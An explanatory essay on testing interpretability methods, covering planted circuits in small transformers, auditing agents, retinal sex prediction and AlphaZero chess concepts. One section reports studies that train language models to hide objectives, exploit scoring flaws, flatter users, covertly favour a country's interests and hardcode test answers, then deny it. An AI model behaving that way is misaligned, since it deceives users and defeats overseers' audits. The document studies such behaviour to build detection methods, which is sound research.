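Researchers can also choose the algorithm that a network follows. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. One such program calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". In the compiled network, one layer marks each "x" and an attention head then averages the marks. A correct explanation of the network has to describe those two steps.

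Unlike trained networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights, and each variable in the program has its own part of the activity. Lindner and colleagues compressed some compiled networks by training to make them more realistic. One compressed network still sorted lists almost perfectly, but it no longer followed the program exactly. The program recorded each item's destination by activating one of several separate positions, whereas the compressed network seemed to store it as a single number. A researcher who used the original program as the answer key would have marked a faithful explanation of this network as wrong.

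In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits, nearly all taken from Tracr. During training, they replaced a variable in the program and the matching part of the network with values from another input, then adjusted the network until its output matched the program's. An earlier version of this training left the rest of the network free to influence the output, so they also replaced activity outside the circuit and penalised any resulting change in the output.

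Gupta and colleagues used 16 networks with planted circuits to compare five methods of finding circuits. ACDC, which tests each connection by intervening on it, was clearly better than subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison, based on circuits that people found by hand, had shown no significant difference between the two. But planting the circuits may have affected the result. Subnetwork probing relies on gradients, which were very small in these networks, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained them until every replacement gave the right output.

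In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested the score that researchers use to grade circuits. They used ten of the InterpBench networks and four circuits that people had found in ordinary language models. They swapped some parts of each circuit for an equal number of other parts, then compared pairs of the altered circuits. A sound score should give the better rating to the circuit that more often matches the full model's answers on new prompts.

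When the removed parts were filled with activity from other prompts, the worse circuit scored higher in 0.7 to 16.3 per cent of pairs in the InterpBench networks and 4.4 to 7.8 per cent in the ordinary models. When they were filled with zeros, the figure reached 70 per cent in two of the InterpBench networks. In some cases, a circuit that reproduced fewer of the model's answers scored higher than the known circuit.

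The results from replacing activity with zeros need some caution. Gupta and colleagues had already found that this makes parts outside the planted circuit matter, which may mean that the circuits are "not entirely true". Geng and colleagues also used another intervention test, rather than overlap with the known circuit, to decide which circuit was better. Their results still show that a better search for circuits will not help if the better circuit scores worse.

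### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers can plant a whole pattern of behavior in a language model. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored it and to conceal this objective when questioned. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) point out in *AuditBench* that such exercises need available auditors, who cannot repeat the search once they know the answer.

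Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess to it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

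With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. That tool used a second language model to write many different text openings, which the model under investigation then completed outside the usual chat format.

Tools that read or changed internal activity were less effective. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

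The agent sometimes failed even when the tool gave it a good clue. One model faked solutions to programming problems by hardcoding the answers that the tests expected. An SAE revealed units for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. The benchmark therefore measures how well this agent uses a tool, which may underestimate what the tool makes possible. Success also doesn't necessarily show that the agent learned anything about the computation behind the behaviour, since it only has to name the behaviour and can often do so by chatting with the model.

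### Does success carry over to ordinary models?

A planted pattern is often easier to find than one a model learns by itself. Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn planted triggers especially strongly. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its activity, while a fault that arises during ordinary training might be more spread out. Each InterpBench network performs only one task. Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled models "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

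The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily an agent can find it. Averaged over all the tools, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which type most resembles a model that developed a hidden objective by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend testing every tool on models trained in several ways.

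Most of these tests also use patterns that people can easily recognise. Casper and colleagues chose triggers that the general public would know, and a radiologist who sees a heat map centred on a hospital tag immediately recognises the problem. But the networks that recognise race from X-rays use a pattern that nobody has been able to name or locate. The blurred background is a little more like this, and the methods did badly on it. Success with tags and stickers is therefore weak evidence that a method can reveal an unfamiliar pattern. Korznikov and colleagues' features avoid this problem because they are random directions with no meaning to people, but they are much simpler than anything in a language model.

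The answer key may be wrong, as it was for the compressed sorting network. To check that a model uses what they planted, researchers have to intervene on it, as Adebayo and colleagues did by adding tags and Gupta and colleagues did by replacing activity. These checks have the same weaknesses as other interventions. For example, adding a tag shows that the network responds to it, but not whether it responds to the letters or to a bright rectangle. Even a correct key may not be the only correct description, since Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations that fitted one tiny network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, recommends more benchmarks with known circuits, but leaves open whether explanations of a model's mechanisms have an objective ground truth.

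Researchers who build these tests reply that a method's failure is still informative. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that cannot find the circuit in a tiny network with one task will not give faithful results in a large language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make the same argument about SAEs, which are built on the assumption that a model's activity is a sum of separate directions. The artificial data satisfy that assumption exactly, so an SAE that fails on them is unlikely to work on a real model.

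This argument is sound only if the planted case is easier in every way that matters to the method. The small gradients in the InterpBench networks may have made the task harder for methods that rely on gradients, and those methods might do better on an ordinary model. Casper and colleagues are unsure how strongly failure on their benchmark counts against a tool. Failure is stronger evidence against a method when another method succeeds on the same data. For example, TopK recovered nearly all of the equally common features, while three other SAE designs recovered almost none from the same data, so those designs did not fail because the features were impossible to find.

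## How can an unfamiliar pattern be confirmed without asking whether it looks right?

A researcher who suspects that an ordinary model relies on an unfamiliar pattern has no known correct explanation to compare against, and usually cannot plant the pattern in another model because nobody knows exactly what it is. The researcher can still check what else would have to be true if the explanation were correct. Suppose a network can distinguish men's eyes from women's, and the explanation is that it uses the blood vessels. Then the vessels should differ between men and women in photographs the network was not trained on, and altering the vessels in a photograph should change the network's classification. Either prediction could fail, regardless of whether an eye specialist finds the explanation plausible.

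### A difference that specialists had not noticed

In 2018, Poplin and colleagues trained a neural network on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. According to *Retinal Imaging as a Window into Cardiovascular Health* (2025), the training data came from 284,335 patients, and the network predicted the sex of other patients with an AUC of 0.97. Eye specialists knew of no sign that would let them do the same.

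*Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health* reports that the heat maps highlighted the blood vessels, the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the macula (the area responsible for sharp central vision). These are the most prominent structures in any retinal photograph, so the maps ruled out few explanations for the result.

Two years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had replicated the finding and that Poplin and colleagues had not shared their network. Ophthalmologists had suggested explanations ranging from the shape of the vessels to traces of mascara. Dieck and colleagues trained their own network on photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study that had also supplied some of the original data. The network was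 right 82.9 per cent of the time.

Later results varied with the data:

- *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors* (2020) also reached an AUC of 0.97, by combining several photographs of each person.
- Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reached 0.93 on UK Biobank, where their network was right 86.5 per cent of the time. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, it was right 78.6 per cent of the time.
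- *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes a network by Munk and colleagues with an AUC of 0.80.

At Moorfields, the network was right for 85.4 per cent of eyes with a healthy fovea (the centre of the macula) and 69.4 per cent of eyes with a diseased fovea. The pattern is therefore valid outside the collection the network was trained on, but less reliable in diseased eyes.

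Dieck and colleagues also tested a falsifiable explanation, that the network recognised women by a patchwork pattern in the retina. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off at random, which might produce such a patchwork. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and therefore no patchwork, so if the explanation were right, the network should have classified them as male. It classified 33 of 36 as female, and the team rejected the explanation.

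### From heat maps to measurements

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used a network's heat maps only as a source of ideas. Their study had four phases:

1. They trained a network on photographs of healthy eyes. Its AUC was 0.66 and 0.73 on two sets of new photographs, while a copy trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing.
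2. They examined heat maps, along with photographs that a program had altered to look more male or more female to the network. The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like structures and a sharper optic disc. From these impressions, the team wrote 14 hypotheses, each with a measurement and a direction, such as a darker area around the optic disc in men.
3. They took the measurements on 100 new photographs and kept the nine hypotheses that held. (The published table shows ten significant differences, but they retested nine.)
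4. They tested those nine on another 400 photographs, and five held again.

Men's vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was darker in men.

The heat maps came from Guided Grad-CAM, one of the methods that had failed Adebayo and colleagues' sanity checks. This matters less here because the last two phases did not use the network or its heat maps. A misleading map would only have added hypotheses that were likely to fail. For example, the maps repeatedly highlighted the optic disc, but none of the three hypotheses about the disc itself (that it was larger, brighter or sharper-edged in men) survived.

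Testing twice also protects against luck. A false hypothesis has about a 5 per cent chance of passing one test at the usual threshold and a 0.25 per cent chance of passing two. With 14 hypotheses, the chance that any false one passes both is at most about 14 × 0.0025, or 3.5 per cent. The second test also gave much smaller differences. Men's and women's average numbers of branches differed by 1.07 standard deviations in the first test and 0.27 in the second.

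The published p-values match one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. One-sided tests are legitimate here because the team had stated each direction beforehand. With two-sided tests, only three of the five differences would have passed: the number of branches, the number of branching points (nearly the same measurement) and the darker area around the disc.

### Teaching the pattern to people

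Delavari and colleagues next tested whether people could learn these differences. The participants were 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people without medical experience of retinal photographs. They saw 100 pairs of photographs, each with one man's eye and one woman's, and were asked which was the man's. They then trained for about 15 minutes, with a short lesson on the new features and 50 practice pairs with the correct answers, and took the test again.

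The ophthalmologists improved from 51.6 to 65.9 per cent and the others from 52.0 to 66.2 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The specialists had no advantage from their years of examining retinas. The researchers compare this with an earlier study of people who sort day-old chicks by sex, in which novices matched professionals once someone had pointed out the decisive feature.

The improvement is large, but its cause is unclear because every participant received both the lesson and the practice. The size of the measured differences gives some reason to think the practice mattered. If the measurements follow a bell curve, someone who always chose the eye with more branching points would be right about 58 per cent of the time. Combining all five differences perfectly would give about 65 per cent if they were unrelated, but they overlap, so the true figure is probably lower. Participants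 did slightly better than that. They may have learned something else from the practice pairs, or they may judge vessels better than the measuring software does.

Dieck and colleagues had less success with a similar lesson. In an online quiz, they taught people to use the angle between certain vessels, gave them 50 practice photographs and then tested them on 50 more. The average score was 54 per cent, only slightly better than guessing, though the best participants reached about 70 per cent. Participants judged one photograph at a time, which is harder than choosing between two.

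### New chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself and is stronger than any human player. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked inside the network for ideas that strong players do not already have. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's activity, and found and filtered the directions as follows:

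1. They chose positions in which two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move, because these were more likely to involve something the program had learned late.
2. For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with weaker ones from its search. They looked for a direction v such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred continuation and z⁻ is its activity along a weaker one. They favoured directions that involved few neurons. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.
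3. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the others. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.
4. To test for novelty, they tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from the activity that AlphaZero's own games produced in the network, and again from the activity that human games produced. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error. This removed another 27.1 per cent.

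Of every 1,000 candidates, only about 17 or 18 would pass both filters (1,000 × 0.024 × 0.729).

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. Next, they studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

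| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. The pawn move weakened the opposing king enough for AlphaZero to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. Players normally avoid this exchange, and a grandmaster called another plan based on the same concept "not natural". Before studying the concept, the grandmaster solved none of its four puzzles, and afterwards solved two of four. If the researchers had asked only whether the plans looked sensible, they might have discarded the concept.

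Performance improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because these results cannot give one below about 0.32 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero rather than seven, which is still evidence of learning, but much weaker.

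Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept because the sample was small. They also acknowledge that the new puzzles may have differed in difficulty and that the examples may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for surprising moves. A second group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games could have tested this. The researchers did make that comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned more from a concept's examples than from random positions. But the examples helped it more than random positions did even when it was tested on random positions, so some of the benefit was general.

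### Real, teachable and possibly unused

A lesson can succeed even if the explanation of the network is false. Suppose a network recognised women by traces of mascara, a possibility suggested to Dieck and colleagues. A researcher looking at its heat maps might still notice the vessels, confirm on new photographs that men's and women's vessels differ, and teach ophthalmologists to use the difference. Every test would succeed because the pattern is real and people can learn it, even though the network was using mascara.

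Delavari and colleagues never changed the vessels in a photograph to see whether the network's answer changed. They point out that the trained participants performed about as well as the network. This is consistent with people having learned to use all the evidence the network uses, but doesn't establish it, because two methods can be equally accurate while using different evidence. The researchers had raised the same doubt about earlier work, in which measurements were chosen from clinical knowledge, so nobody could tell whether a network used the same ones. Their own hypotheses are more closely connected to the network because they came from its heat maps and altered images, though that connection still depends on the researchers' impressions of those pictures.

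The chess concepts are more closely connected to the network, since each began as a direction in AlphaZero's own activity. But a direction that distinguishes preferred from weaker continuations might accompany the choice of move without influencing it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that a concept can be present in the network but unused. They amplified some directions inside AlphaZero to study their effect, but only for themes that people had already labelled. For the new concepts, the grandmasters' results show that the examples contained something learnable, but whether AlphaZero chooses its moves because of those directions remains open.

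### What teaching leaves out

Teaching also favours patterns that people can learn. The teachability filter would have removed any real chess concept that the earlier version of AlphaZero could not learn from a few examples, though many of the concepts that failed may have been useless or specific to one position. The 2023 version of the study describes a concept that a grandmaster did not learn, but this failure is weak evidence of whether the concept is real or whether AlphaZero uses it.

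Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, give a reason to expect many such patterns. They tested how well the layers of another grandmaster-level chess network represent human concepts, such as control of the centre. The test identified these concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones, which contribute more to the network's playing strength. The deeper layers might contain the same concepts in a form the test missed, or they might use ideas that players have no name for.

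The retinal research has a similar gap. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) describe a formula that predicts sex from 42 measurements of the retina, including its colour and the angles of its vessels. Its AUC was 80.4 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for Poplin and colleagues' network. The two used different photographs, but the gap suggests that the network uses something the measurements do not include. Dieck and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their quiz, and think the missing features may be "even unconceivable to us".

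The network that Delavari and colleagues studied was also much weaker than the one that produced the surprising result. Poplin and colleagues trained theirs on about 540 times as many photographs, so it may have learned patterns that the weaker network did not. An explanation of the weaker network may therefore not apply to theirs.

### Four steps toward confirmation

National University of Singapore's *An explainable AI framework for scientific discovery and high-stakes applications* (2026) describes a proposal for turning patterns that AI systems find into testable hypotheses. The studies of eyes and chess suggest four steps for doing this when the aim is also to explain the model. The claim that a network recognises men's eyes by their more branched vessels can serve as an example.

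An unfamiliar pattern can be tested by stating beforehand what it predicts. The prediction needs to be specific. "The network uses the optic disc" rules out almost nothing, whereas "men have more branching points" specifies what to measure and which sex should have more. Until such a prediction has been tested, the explanation is only a hypothesis. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict sex from retinal images of people with diabetic eye disease. The heat maps highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. They suggest that the disease may threaten different parts of the eye in each sex, but present this as an idea for further research.

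Researchers can test the pattern on new photographs. These should come from the setting where people will use the model, and should not have been used to train the network or form the hypothesis. If researchers start with many hypotheses, they need a second set of new photographs to retest the ones that pass.

Researchers could test the explanation by erasing some of the small branches from photographs of men's eyes and rerunning the network. If the explanation is correct, the network should become less likely to answer "male", and erasing equally large areas elsewhere should have less effect. DeGrave and colleagues made the same kind of comparison when they swapped text markers and random patches on chest X-rays. Success would be strong evidence for the explanation, but not proof.

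**Compare it with a rival explanation.** Men's eyes are longer on average than women's, and Yamashita and colleagues report that in both sexes, longer eyes tend to have a more typically male retina. A network might therefore estimate the length of the eye from many small clues, of which branching is only one. How far a result favours one explanation over the other depends on how well each predicts it:

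odds after the test = odds before × (probability of the result if the explanation is true ÷ probability of the result if the rival is true)

Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of finding more branches in men's vessels if the network uses branching, and an 80 per cent chance if it uses eye length. Finding more branches would then multiply the odds in favour of branching over eye length by only 1.125. A result that was 90 per cent likely if the network uses branching and 10 per cent likely if it uses eye length would multiply those odds by nine.

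A more decisive test would compare men and women whose eyes are equally long. If the network could no longer tell them apart, eye length would become the better explanation, even though the difference in branching is real and ophthalmologists can learn it. If the network still performed just as well, researchers could reject eye length and match the men and women on branching instead. If that lowered the AUC only part of the way to 0.5, branching, or something closely related to it, would explain some of the network's ability, and the rest would remain unexplained.
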